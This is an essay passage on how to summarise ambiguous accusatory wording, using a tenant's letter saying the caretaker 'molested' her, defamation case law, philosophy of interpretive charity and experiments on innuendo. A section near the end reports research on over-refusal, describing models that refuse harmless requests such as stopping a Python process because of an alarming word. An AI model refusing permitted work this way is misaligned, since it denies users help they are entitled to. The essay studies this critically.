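Most American courts follow the *reasonable-construction rule*. The judge first asks whether a reasonable person, reading the whole publication in context, could take the words in a defamatory sense. If so, the jury decides whether the words had that meaning. Kilbride (2006), in *Tuite v. Corbitt*, describes this rule but declines to adopt it for Illinois. According to *The Headline Problem in Defamation Law* (2026), an article by the law firm Benesch, only Illinois and Ohio depart from it; their innocent-construction rule protects a statement that has a reasonable harmless meaning.

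A Texas couple's son killed himself after a car crash. They believed that a brain injury had made him suicidal, so they wrote in his obituary that he died of injuries from the crash. A newspaper columnist quoted the obituary, without naming the family, in a piece about the secrecy and deception around suicide, and the parents sued. In *The Dallas Morning News, Inc. v. Tatum*, Justice Brown held that a reasonable reader could take the column to accuse the parents of deception, but they lost because the accusation was an opinion. Brown also wrote that a jury should settle the meaning when the language is ambiguous.

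A reasonable person's reading can just as easily be the grave one. *Norton v. Livingston*, a Vermont case from 1892, concerned a newspaperman who had written that Luman Norton was the only insurance agent in the state "who has been convicted in open court of wilful perjury". The newspaperman argued that "convicted" could mean that Norton's own testimony had exposed him as a liar. Judge Rowell rejected this reading as strained. He reasoned that people in general would understand that a court had found Norton guilty, so there was no ambiguity for a jury to resolve.

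Stocker and Norton together are good evidence that the approach favours neither accuser nor accused. A policy of always leaning towards the milder reading, or always towards the harsher one, wouldn't consistently protect the same side either. In a defamation case, the accused sues the accuser, so a milder reading helps the accuser, as it helped Mrs Stocker. In the caretaker letter, a milder reading helps the accused man.

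American practice supports the likeliest-reading policy less well when the words are truly ambiguous. The judge first rules on which meanings are possible, so notes on jury instructions by Utah State Courts (2022) call the jury's role "very limited". But a judge who finds two reasonable meanings has to let the jury choose between them. A model that writes only the likelier reading into a summary makes both decisions itself, and the officer never learns that another reading was possible.

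English judges now make both decisions as well, since Parliament has almost abolished juries in defamation cases. They at least have a reason to settle on one meaning, because they can't otherwise say whether the statement was defamatory. Kerr accepts this *single-meaning rule* as practical, although an earlier judge had called it artificial. An AI model writing a summary has no case to decide, so it can give two meanings.

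### When the errors cost different amounts

Always choosing the likelier reading sets the threshold at one half, which is right only if both errors are equally harmful. With *A* = 100 and *M* = 50, this policy gives a letter with a p of 0.6 the grave reading, even though the expected harm is 40 for that reading and 30 for the benign one.

The policy does much worse when missing a true accusation is the more harmful error. If *M* is 500 and p is 0.3, the benign reading has an expected harm of 150 and the grave reading 70. The policy still chooses the benign reading and misses all thirty true reports in every hundred letters. It recognises true accusations only when they are more likely than not. If a woman's neighbours mostly use "molested" to mean "bothered", the policy will misread her report of abuse as a complaint like theirs, unless something else in her letter sets it apart.

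However, the policy goes wrong only when p is between 0.5 and the threshold. That range is 0.5 to 0.67 when *M* is 50, and about 0.17 to 0.5 when *M* is 500. For letters with clear context, p mostly falls outside both ranges, and in those cases the likelier reading also has the lower expected loss.

The policy can also be defended when nobody knows which error is worse. Expected harm depends only on the average estimate of the harm from each error, so if the averages for *A* and *M* are equal, the threshold is one half, even though either harm could turn out to be much larger. But a housing office usually knows more, such as whether a report of abuse leads to a discreet phone call or to an immediate suspension. A false accusation does far more harm in the second case.

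### Reporting words and deciding what to do

Defenders of the policy can reply that someone who reports words doesn't decide what follows from them. A court interpreter who softened a witness's testimony because the defendant might go to prison would be doing part of the jury's job. On this view, the model should say what the tenant most probably meant, and the housing officer should weigh the consequences.

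This division of work also keeps the model and the officer from both applying the same caution. If the model reports abuse only when p is above 0.67, because false accusations are harmful, and the officer then hesitates over those reports for the same reason, the office ends up more cautious than anyone intended. Letters with a p of 0.6 reach the officer as complaints about pestering, so the officer never considers whether they describe abuse.

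The reply works if the officer can check the original and understand it. But the person deciding often sees only the summary or translation, as did the Israeli police who arrested the construction worker over his greeting.

News readers often stop at the summary too. Benesch cites a 2014 survey in which only four in ten Americans had gone beyond the headlines on a news subject in the previous week. Benesch also cites research suggesting that people share about 75% of links on Facebook without clicking on them. In one Illinois case, a newspaper's front page said that a woman had kidnapped a girl. The article inside explained that she was the girl's mother and was allegedly fleeing an abusive husband. The court held that the article made the front page legally harmless, but that does little to help the mother if most people saw only the front page.

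A housing officer has more reason to read on than someone scrolling through the news, but the office uses summaries so that staff don't have to read every letter. An officer who sees "tenant complains of being pestered" has no particular reason to open the letter, while one who sees "tenant reports sexual abuse" may open it, find the word "molested", and think it confirms the summary.

If the officer is to make the decision, the summary has to mention both the likelier reading and the chance that the tenant meant something else.

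## The case for the benign reading

A model with a benign default writes "tenant complains that the caretaker bothered her" unless the rest of the letter makes it clear that she meant abuse. At p = 0.6 it would still write "bothered", although the tenant probably meant abuse. Defenders of this policy therefore have to explain why a model should sometimes report the less likely meaning. They can argue that false accusations do more harm than missed ones, that people owe each other charity when they interpret each other's words, or that believing ill of someone requires more evidence than believing other things.

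### The harm of accusing the innocent

The argument from harm goes back at least to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Flowerree sets it out in *Interpretation under Oppression* before criticising it. When we judge things, only the truth matters, so we should follow the evidence, but when we judge people, we also honour or punish them. Punishing an innocent person is worse than failing to punish a guilty one. So we should lean towards thinking well of people, "interpreting for the best whatever is doubtful" about them, until we have clear evidence of wrongdoing. Aquinas accepted that this would lead to mistakes, but thought that protecting innocent people justified them.

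A community can punish people without a court. In Flowerree's example, a child commits a terrible crime and the neighbours decide that the parents, Anna and Bill, must have been negligent or abusive. Friends abandon them, strangers harass them, and they move to another town. A careful investigation then finds that they were loving and competent parents. A caretaker could lose as much if one line in a summary started a rumour.

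However, the premise about punishment implies only that *A* is larger than *M*. The threshold is therefore above one half, but perhaps not far above it. With *A* = 100 and *M* = 50, a model that must choose one reading should still report abuse at p = 0.7. The benign reading would be justified at p = 0.9 only if a false accusation were more than nine times as bad as a missed case of abuse.

Flowerree's own objection is that the argument leaves out harm to anyone except the person being judged. When God asked Adam whether he had eaten the forbidden fruit, Adam answered that Eve had given it to him. Accepting this excuse is kind to Adam but puts the blame on Eve. Similarly, if the tenant meant abuse, a mild reading of the letter protects the caretaker but harms the tenant.

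Flowerree also predicts that people will give the benefit of the doubt unevenly. Thinking ill of a powerful person can be risky, as when a churchgoer accuses a pastor, but thinking ill of an outsider usually isn't. So calls for the benefit of the doubt will tend to protect people with high status. She supports this with examples from churches and politics, not measurements. A language model has no job or friends to lose, but it learned from text by people who did, so it could well have picked up the same habit.

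### A duty of charity

The *principle of charity* tells an interpreter to choose, among the readings that the words allow, one that shows the speaker as reasonable or well-meaning. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, defends a version of it as a moral duty between people who are arguing with each other. Each should assume that the other has reasons worth hearing, given how she sees the world, however clumsily she expresses them. The duty is *pro tanto*, which means that it always counts for something but other duties can outweigh it. Her main argument has four steps:

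1. Someone who argues with you at least claims to treat you as an equal whose reasons matter.
2. If he makes no proper effort to find out what your reasons are, the claim is a pretence.
3. The pretence humiliates you, because he accepts your respect and gives none back.
4. So anyone who chooses to argue with you owes you that effort.

Stevens also argues from consequences, for readers who don't accept the previous argument. People are hurt when they discover that a hearing was only for show, and someone whose words nobody understands has no say in decisions that affect her. Stevens compares this to letting a person raise her hand in a vote and then not counting it.

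Both arguments seem to apply to a complaint to a housing office, even though it isn't a debate. The office invites tenants to write, and this tenant is writing in her second language. Stevens rejects the view that badly expressed arguments deserve less effort, because many people can't express themselves better and are owed the same respect. She also notes that an interpreter can't rely on asking alone, because people often jump to one meaning without noticing another.

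The philosopher Trudy Govier warned that a very charitable interpreter may end up replacing the other person's thoughts with his own. Stevens replies that charity should aim at how things look to the speaker, and that interpreters should, where they can, offer the speaker their reading and invite corrections. Her later paper, *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, calls charity aimed at the speaker's perspective *emic* and contrasts it with *egocentric* charity, which looks for whatever makes most sense to the interpreter. She now thinks that emic charity can also go wrong when used alone, because an interpreter may understand why a reason persuades someone else without taking it seriously, so she recommends combining the two.

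Suppose an officer reads "molested" as "bothered" because he finds it hard to imagine abuse in a building he manages. This is egocentric charity, since it relies on what he finds plausible. Emic charity would have him ask what this tenant meant, given her Spanish and the events of her summer. She might have meant "bothered" or "abused". Stevens's duty therefore supports working hard to find the writer's meaning more than it supports defaulting to the benign reading.

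Charity can also lead an interpreter away from the truth. Stevens cites Melamed's complaint about historians of philosophy who won't attribute a "crazy" view to a great thinker even when the text supports it. An officer makes a similar mistake if he is sure that no caretaker of his would do such a thing. Stevens also describes what Lewiński calls the paradox of charity, in which one person criticises another and a charitable reading of either makes the other look worse. She also cites Lockard, who says that people demand charity more often from minority speakers who criticise mainstream views than from their opponents, and that this demand can silence a fair objection.

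Accusations make this problem acute because, as Flowerree points out, nobody can be fully charitable to both the accuser and the accused. Calling the accuser sincere but mistaken sounds like a kind compromise, but it treats the accuser as unreliable about their central claim. For example, Christine Blasey Ford testified that Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her when they were in high school. He denied it, and some people responded that they believed that she believed it. Assuming that the tenant must have picked the wrong English word could treat her as unreliable in the same way. The assumption may be true, but a model needs some evidence for it beyond the wish to be kind to everyone.

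### Needing more evidence to think ill of someone

Basu defends *moral encroachment*, the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. She applies Rudner's argument about drugs and belt buckles to beliefs about people. Falsely believing that someone did wrong can harm or insult them, so we need more evidence to believe it than to believe something harmless.

The usual example concerns John Hope Franklin, the first black member of the Cosmos Club, where almost all the staff were black. A woman at the club took him for a member of staff. Her guess was likely to be right, yet many philosophers think she wasn't justified in basing it on his race.

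Gardiner explains the mistake without appealing to morality, saying the woman overlooked the relevant possibility that Franklin was a member. Basu replies that this possibility seemed remote only because the club had discriminated against black people. She adds that the woman should have considered it even if Franklin had turned out to work there, because ignoring it would have been racist.

Even if Basu is right, her conclusion doesn't by itself justify defaulting to the benign reading. On her view, the woman shouldn't conclude that Franklin is on the staff, but she can avoid that without concluding that he is a member. Similarly, a model that lacks the evidence to write "abuse" may also lack the evidence to write "bothered", and it could leave the question open.

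The example also shows a risk in the mild reading. The main evidence for that reading of the letter is that the tenant's first language is Spanish, which is a fact about a group she belongs to. If she did mean abuse, a model that settled on "bothered" for that reason would have misread her much as the woman misread Franklin. Her first language is still good evidence about her choice of words, and a model should use it. But anyone who thinks group evidence is too weak to justify accusing the caretaker should hesitate before using it to dismiss the tenant.

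*Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) discusses cases with moral risks on both sides. In its main example, a student tells her professor that another student has sexually assaulted her. The professor has learned in training that universities disciplined the accused in 70 of the 100 cases reported in the state the year before. Under a *Benefit of the Doubt Norm*, the professor should be cautious, because punishing an innocent person is much worse than excusing a guilty one. Under a *Victim Deference Norm*, the professor should lean towards believing the student, because women's complaints of assault so often go unanswered. Many people feel the pull of both norms, but few would claim to know exactly how much more one matters than the other.

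Babic and Johnson King model mathematically how someone in this position should revise a belief, and find that people who are as unsure as possible about the two norms often behave like people who don't care about either. They call this "moral spinelessness" and recommend being somewhat bolder. Although their professor has to decide whether an accusation is true and the summariser has to decide whether the tenant made one, both norms apply to the letter too, and a benign default follows only the first norm.

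Babic and Johnson King also let the moral stakes affect the probability itself, so that a person becomes confident of a damaging claim more slowly. A model that followed them and also weighed the stakes when deciding what to write would count the harm of a false accusation twice. Other defenders of encroachment hold that the stakes raise the level of confidence needed for belief but don't change the probability. Their version avoids the double counting and leads to much the same choices as the threshold.

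### Courts that preferred the milder meaning

For a long time, English judges read ambiguous words as harmless by default. When the common-law courts began to hear defamation cases in the sixteenth century, so many people sued that the judges looked for ways to turn them away. Under the doctrine of *mitior sensus*, Latin for "the milder sense", a plaintiff had to rule out every harmless meaning of the words.

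*The Reform of the Innocent Construction Rule in Illinois* (Donenberg, 1984) gives an extreme example from 1608. Sir Thomas Holt sued someone for saying that Holt had struck his cook on the head with a cleaver so that half the head lay on one shoulder and half on the other. Holt lost. The court held that the words did not accuse him of murder, since the cook might still be alive. The milder reading therefore helped the accuser, as it later helped Mrs Stocker.

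In 1807 an English chief justice wrote that courts had long since abandoned the doctrine and now read words as everyone else does. The Illinois Supreme Court also rejected it, in an 1842 case about the words "You are a damned thief". The court instead held a speaker responsible for words "in the sense in which he spoke them", which is also the sense a housing office needs.

In 1962 the same court adopted something close to the old doctrine in *John v. Tribune Co.* The Chicago Tribune had reported a prostitution raid on an apartment building and said that the building's 57-year-old owner also used the names Eve Spiro and Eve John. A 27-year-old tenant there, who had nothing to do with the raid, was actually named Eve Spiro John. She lost her lawsuit because the court held that a list of aliases refers only to the person named first. The court added that words "capable of being read innocently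 must be so read". It didn't need this *innocent-construction rule* to decide the case, but lower courts later applied it dozens of times.

The rule had a sensible purpose. In 1962 a newspaper could be liable for a false statement even if it had taken every care, and supporters of the rule thought it gave the press more freedom to discuss public affairs. But judges looked for harmless meanings that few readers would have thought of. Donenberg reports that one court took "slumlord" to mean a man who owned buildings in a poor and dirty neighbourhood. Another took "he was a lousy agent" to mean that an agency relationship had been unsatisfactory. In 1977, however, an appellate court refused to excuse an anti-gay slur, even though the court's dictionary also listed "cigarette" as a meaning.

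According to Donenberg, the rule also encouraged journalists to word damaging statements ambiguously, since an ambiguous accusation was safe. Similarly, once users learned that a moderation system always accepts the harmless sense of a word, they could use that word to threaten people.

The Illinois Supreme Court made the correction in *Chapski v. Copley Press* (1982). Robert Chapski was a lawyer who had represented the mother of a two-year-old girl in a custody case. Some months later the girl died, and the mother's boyfriend was convicted of involuntary manslaughter. A local paper ran 13 articles about the events, including one headlined "Who's to blame?", and Chapski said they falsely implied that he had acted illegally and unethically. A disciplinary panel found that his work for the mother had nothing to do with the death. The lower courts still dismissed his case, partly because a reader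 could take the articles as criticism of the legal system.

The Supreme Court sent the case back. It said that judges had strained to find unnatural meanings, even though the rule required them to give words their "natural and obvious meaning". Under *Chapski*, a judge must read a statement in context and can prefer an innocent meaning only if it is reasonable, but a reasonable innocent meaning prevails even if the damaging one is more likely. Donenberg thought the court should have let juries choose between reasonable meanings, as most states do.

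A model could follow a similar rule and write "bothered" whenever that is a natural reading of the whole letter. This would clearly improve on *mitior sensus*, because it would rule out the mild meaning if, for instance, the tenant describes the caretaker touching her. But the mild meaning may still be a natural reading at p = 0.8, when most such letters report abuse.

These legal rules also decide only who may sue over words. The court that found "slumlord" harmless did not tell anyone to paraphrase it as owning buildings in a poor neighbourhood. Its judgment quoted the original word, so readers could see how the judges had interpreted it. A summariser that writes "bothered" removes the original word, which courts do not normally do.

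### When the user is the suspect

Defaulting to the benign reading is much easier to justify when the serious reading would accuse the user. A programmer who asks how to "kill a Python process" wants to stop a running program. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models that take spoken input, uses this question to explain *over-refusal*, which is refusing a request that a model could safely answer. The model reacts to the word "kill" and fails to account for its ordinary meaning in programming.

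Refusing wastes the programmer's time and implies that he is planning violence. Answering does almost no harm even if he is, because instructions for stopping a program are useless to a murderer. So *M* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1. The same reasoning applies to many words with a violent and a harmless sense, since an answer to the harmless question rarely helps someone who meant the violent one.

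The case for the benign reading doesn't cover requests where the same answer would serve a harmless purpose or a harmful one. "How do I break into a car?" may come from an owner who has lost the keys or from a thief, and the instructions are the same. The uncertainty is about the user's intent, not the meaning of the words. A benign default is much harder to defend there, because a mistake gives the thief the instructions.

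OpenAI publishes guidance, called the Model Spec, on how its models should treat users' requests. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI told models to assume the best intentions and to ask clarifying questions when necessary, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models should understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want.

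This sounds closer to working out the most likely meaning than to always assuming the harmless one. Under the Spec, models should also respect firm safety limits and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, so the stakes still matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the previous one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

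Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns its model, Claude, against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. It also suggests that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer. This is much the same calculation as for the caretaker letter, with *p* as the share of senders who mean the worse thing. It supports answering the question about the Python process, but not a benign default for every request.

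Models still refuse some harmless requests because of a single word. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models on prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers took prompts that a model had refused and replaced one alarming word with a harmless synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. The alarming word therefore caused some of the refusals, but the models still refused most of the prompts after it was replaced, so most refusals probably had other causes too.

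A model can make fewer such refusals without becoming much more dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gave small models examples of how to respond to harmful requests. When the examples explained why a request was a problem without refusing it, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, answered 81% of the harmless prompts on one older test, compared with 52% when the examples also contained an outright refusal. On two sets of harmful prompts, it answered 6% of each, up from 4% and 3%. Larger and newer models may respond differently.

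*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models have nearly solved the older tests of over-refusal but still have difficulty with a harder part of OR-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the harmless prompts in that part. The rate in everyday use is presumably far lower, because the test consists of prompts that tend to set off refusals. The model itself refused only 6.2% of the test prompts. A separate program that screens requests blocked another 17.4%, so teaching the model to read ambiguous words better would not have helped with those.

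## The case for stating both readings

A summary that gives only one reading of the caretaker letter will sometimes be wrong, and the officer can't tell when. At p = 0.3, "tenant complains of being pestered" misreports thirty letters in every hundred. A flag that gives both readings, with a fair estimate of how likely each is, misreports none. It also suits both sides of the philosophical argument about evidence, because it asserts only what the evidence supports, as Weber asks, and avoids drawing a damaging conclusion about the caretaker on weak grounds, which is Basu's worry.

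A flag also passes the decision to an officer who may know the tenant and have her whole file, whereas the model has only one letter. Suppose the file holds an earlier letter in which she wrote that a neighbour's dog "molested" her at night, and that she is five times as likely to have written it if she meant "bothered" this time too. The odds that she meant abuse fall from 3 to 7 to 3 to 35, so p drops from 0.3 to about 0.08. Suppose instead that the file holds complaints from two other tenants about the caretaker touching them, and that such complaints are ten times as likely if she meant abuse. The odds rise to 30 to 7, and p to about 0.81. The same flag can therefore lead an officer to opposite conclusions, each reasonable given what is in the file.

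This advantage depends on a reader who can find out more. A rule that deletes posts automatically can't use a flag, so a moderation system has to send flagged posts to a person.

### What a flag can look like

The simplest way to flag an ambiguous word is to keep it and mark it as doubtful. Copying "molested" into an English summary isn't enough, because an English reader will take it to mean sexual abuse. Quotation marks alone may make things worse, since an officer could read them as doubt about the tenant's honesty. Keeping the word works better in translation, where the translator can leave *cogió* in the text, followed by "picked up" and "had sex with" in brackets, so that any colleague who knows the writer's dialect can settle the meaning later.

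A translator's note adds the reason for the doubt. It takes more space, but the reader can check the reason against what they know about the writer. An officer who knows that the tenant grew up speaking English can infer from a note about Spanish that the harmless reading is much less likely.

A model can also write out both renderings with a probability for each. This is the most compact form, and the officer can use the numbers directly, but it becomes unwieldy if a sentence has several ambiguous words. Three words with two senses each produce eight versions.

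A bad flag for the caretaker letter might read:

> Possible sexual abuse by caretaker. Tenant may not have meant this.

A better one combines all three forms:

> The tenant writes that the caretaker "molested me all summer". Her first language is Spanish, in which *molestar* means "to bother", so she may be complaining of a nuisance (about a 70% chance) or reporting sexual abuse (about 30%). This note is based only on her choice of word.

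The bad flag opens with the accusation and attaches it to the man, not to the word. It then expresses doubt without giving a reason or naming the other meaning. The better flag is much longer, which is a real drawback in an office that wants a line or two per letter. A shorter version could read: "Tenant (Spanish speaker) says caretaker 'molested' her: 7 in 10 'bothered', 3 in 10 'sexually abused'." This omits the last sentence and the explanation of the Spanish verb, but experiments on suspicion suggest that both are worth keeping.

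### How naming an accusation can spread it

The main objection to flags is that readers tend to believe some of an accusation, however carefully the writer hedges it. An officer who sees "bothered or sexually abused" may remember only "sexually abused."

A newspaper headline can damage someone without asserting that they did anything wrong. Wegner, Wenzlaff, Kerker and Beattie studied such headlines in *Incrimination through Innuendo* (1981). According to *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982), they found that people tended to think the person was guilty even when the accusation came as a question or a denial, such as "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?" or "Maxwell did not strike his teacher". Kapferer, writing about rumours and denials, reports that innuendo was less persuasive than direct accusation but still left a bad impression, even from a source with little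 credibility. A flag should therefore harm the caretaker less than the grave reading alone, but more than silence. However, these headlines offered no harmless reading, so they are more like a flag that raises only the possible accusation than one that gives both readings.

Swann and his colleagues wanted to know why people treat a question as evidence. In their first experiment, they played recorded interviews to 121 of the 155 male students. In some recordings, the interviewer asked a woman only questions that suited an outgoing person, such as what she would do to liven up a party. In others, the interviewer asked only questions that suited a shy person. Some students heard the questions without the answers and then rated the woman from 1 (least outgoing) to 7 (most outgoing). Their average rating was 4.98 after the outgoing questions and 3.77 after the shy ones, compared with 4.40 from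 students who heard no interview. The students who heard only the questions could tell that the questions were biased, but the more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their ratings became, apparently because they assumed that the interviewer already knew something about the woman.

In a second experiment, with 198 men, the researchers told half that the interviewer had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl. In this half, the men who heard only the questions gave almost identical ratings, 4.10 and 4.12. The men who were told nothing about where the questions came from gave ratings of 5.05 and 3.74.

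An officer could easily make the same assumption about a flag, thinking that the software wouldn't mention sexual abuse unless it had found something else. The last sentence of the better flag, which says that the note is based only on the tenant's choice of word, is meant to prevent this. It probably can't work as well as the fishbowl did, because the mention of abuse isn't random but a response to the tenant's use of the word "molested".

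In *Leading Questions and Memory*, Dodd and Bradshaw found a similar effect on memory. Participants watched slides of an accident and then read leading questions about it. They "remembered" details that the questions took for granted, but not when the researchers attributed the questions to the defendant's lawyer. Explaining where a suggestion comes from can therefore weaken its effect. Kapferer's finding about sources with little credibility suggests that the explanation has to be specific, and that a general warning that the software makes mistakes wouldn't do much.

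The size of these effects is uncertain. Swann's participants were all male students at one university, and at least one classic finding about impressions from the same period has not held up. In 1979 Srull and Wyer reported that people who had just read hostile phrases judged a man's ambiguous behaviour more harshly, but *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) repeated the study and found no effect that researchers could routinely detect. Results are also mixed on whether readers still hold a story about bad behaviour against someone after the source withdraws it.

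The finding that innuendo does damage has better support, because it reappeared in a much larger experiment. In *Displacing misinformation about events*, Nyhan and Reifler gave 1,000 Americans short news items about Don Swensen, an invented state senator who suddenly resigned. A control group read only about the resignation. A second group also read innuendo linking it to a bribery investigation. A third read the innuendo, Swensen's denial and a letter from prosecutors stating that he was not under investigation. The fourth group read all of this and also learned that he was leaving to become a university president. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that he had taken bribes or otherwise broken the law.

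| What people read | Rise above the control group, weighted for the experiment's design | Rise above the control group, weighted to match the US population |
|---|---|---|
| Innuendo | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Innuendo and denial | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Innuendo, denial and the new job | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The denial removed less than a third of the damage, even when a letter from prosecutors supported it. The harmless explanation, a new job, removed most of the rest. "Tenant may not have meant this" works like the denial, because it gives the officer a reason to discount one meaning without supplying another. "In Spanish, *molestar* means 'to bother'" works more like the new job, because it supplies the harmless meaning.

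The comparison still favors flags, because Swensen's new job was a fact, while the Spanish meaning is only a possibility. Even people who read about the job thought, on average, that he was "somewhat likely" to have resigned because of a bribery investigation. Very roughly, the harmless explanation left between 8% and 24% of the rise that innuendo alone produced. The earlier calculation assumed that a flag does a tenth as much harm as an outright false accusation. At p = 0.3, the benign reading becomes the better choice once that fraction reaches about a fifth, so the assumption is plausible, but the margin is small.

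Swensen's case also differs from the caretaker's in what readers should believe at the end. Nothing proved Swensen innocent, but the prosecutors' letter and the new job left readers little reason to suspect him. In the caretaker's case, at p = 0.3, an officer should have some suspicion that the tenant was reporting abuse. The flag misleads the officer only if it leads them to believe the probability is much higher than 0.3, and none of these experiments compared readers' beliefs with a correct probability.

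Hinting at an accusation to avoid spreading it, as in "letter contains sensitive language about the caretaker", is probably worse than naming it. Rich and Zaragoza, in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, compared stories that stated a false cause with stories that only implied it. According to Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting*, one version blamed a homeowner's son, and the other mentioned that he was paying off gambling debts. A correction reduced people's reliance on the false information in both cases, but much less when the story had only hinted. The difference remained in a second experiment, where the correction came with another explanation. In a third, people who read the hint didn't disbelieve the correction any more than the others did. Pacific Standard suggests that people hold on more firmly to conclusions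 they have worked out for themselves.

This finding is consistent with Nyhan and Reifler's, because a harmless explanation can undo most of the damage from a hint and still work better against a plain statement. A flag should therefore use the words "sexual abuse" where that is one of the meanings, with the other meaning beside it, so that the officer doesn't have to infer the accusation. But Rich and Zaragoza's readers saw the correction after the story, while an officer sees both meanings at once, before forming any view. That should make the harmless meaning more effective, though Rich and Zaragoza didn't test this.

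The accusation should also stay out of the subject line. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ecker and his team showed 47 students fictional crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim, the culprit or the prosecutor. Students generally felt more positive about the "good guys", but the headline still affected how they felt about the person pictured. A study of 47 students is weak evidence, but leaving "sexual abuse" out of an email's subject line has almost no downside.

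How much the objection matters depends on p, the probability that the writer meant the accusation. If p is 0.02 for each of a hundred letters, flagging them all attributes an accusation to about ninety-eight writers who never made it, and giving only the benign reading is better. If p is 0.5 for each, leaving out the accusation misses about fifty reports of abuse, and no experiment on innuendo suggests that flags do enough harm to justify missing them. The harm also depends on how many people see the flag. Swensen's innuendo was news for the general public, whereas the housing office can show a flag only to the officer handling the letter.

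### Reporting a suspicion in English law

English courts have had to decide whether reporting a suspicion amounts to accusing someone. On 23 December 1958 the Daily Telegraph reported on its front page that the City of London Fraud Squad was inquiring into a company called Rubber Improvement, and named its chairman, John Lewis. The Daily Mail ran a similar report, headed "Fraud Squad Probe Firm". Lewis and the company sued both newspapers. They argued that readers would think them guilty of fraud, or at least think the police suspected them of it. The newspapers replied that their reports were true, and the evidence at trial showed that the police had been inquiring at a shareholder's request.

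The trial judge, Mr Justice Salmon, allowed the jurors to find that the words meant guilt. He asked them to imagine an ordinary man reading the paper over a cup of tea. He said such a man doesn't have a suspicious mind, but doesn't necessarily hold "the scales of justice in delicate equipoise" either. Two juries awarded Lewis and the company £217,000 in total.

In *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph Ltd* (1964), the House of Lords held, with one judge dissenting, that an ordinary reader without special knowledge would not infer guilt from the news of an inquiry. Lord Devlin added that someone who wants to talk about smoke may have to choose words very carefully to avoid suggesting a fire, but that it can be done.

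On this view a careful flag doesn't accuse the caretaker. It can still damage him, and the newspapers never denied that their reports were defamatory. The judges were deciding what a reasonable reader would think, and the juries may have been a better guide to what actual readers thought. The jurors gave only a verdict and a sum, so nobody knows whether they took the reports to mean guilt or just suspicion. But since the inquiry was real, they presumably took the reports to mean more than that there was an inquiry. Swann's students similarly assumed that an interviewer must have had grounds for her questions.

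The single-meaning rule, which made *Stocker v Stocker* a choice between two senses of "strangle", does not apply to *malicious falsehood*, a legal claim over false statements made maliciously that cause financial loss, often to a business. In *Ajinomoto v Asda* (2010), a maker of the sweetener aspartame sued a supermarket for labelling food as having "no hidden nasties" and no aspartame. Shoppers could reasonably take the label to mean that aspartame was unhealthy, or only that some customers preferred to avoid it.

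According to ICLR, a publisher of English law reports, the question was whether the court had to adopt the meaning that the claimant did not allege to be false. The Court of Appeal held that it did not, and refused to extend the single-meaning rule to malicious falsehood. If some shoppers stop buying products with aspartame because they think it is unhealthy, the maker loses those sales, however everyone else reads the packet. A court that considered only the harmless meaning would ignore those lost sales.

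### Putting the probability into words

A flag has to show the reader how likely each meaning is, and ordinary words do this badly. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes a comparison of the percentages that people and language models attach to words such as "maybe" and "probably". A model might use "likely" for a probability of 80%, for example, while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. In the caretaker example, the threshold for choosing the grave reading over the benign one is about 67%. A model could therefore write "she likely means abuse" for a probability above the threshold, while the officer takes it to mean one below.

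Kejriwal also found that the models' estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she", and often shifted when it changed from English to Chinese. Both findings are a problem for a system that summarises letters about men and women in several languages. *When Probably Isn't Enough*, a USC Information Sciences Institute news story about the study, describes a hypothetical patient who considers skipping a shot because the wording of an email has changed, even though the facts are the same.

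Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) found a closer match with people in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a study of 19 models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher numbers. An officer who reads that abuse is "unlikely" will therefore tend to think it less likely than the model meant, which makes a missed accusation more probable.

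Models and people differed most on "possible", which the models took to mean about a 51% chance on average and people about 37%. People also disagree with each other, since some take the word to mean close to zero and others close to 50%. That makes "possible sexual abuse" a particularly bad way to begin a flag. One officer may read it as a remote chance and file the letter with the noise complaints, while another may read it as an even chance and suspend the caretaker.

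Petridis and his colleagues also tested whether models use these words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to match it, and then separately asked what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was about 4.5 points from the original number, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B's was nearly 28 points away. A model that answered 50 every time would do better, with an average error of 25 points. This could matter in an office where one program writes the flags and another sorts them by urgency, because the second program may interpret the first one's words as a quite different probability.

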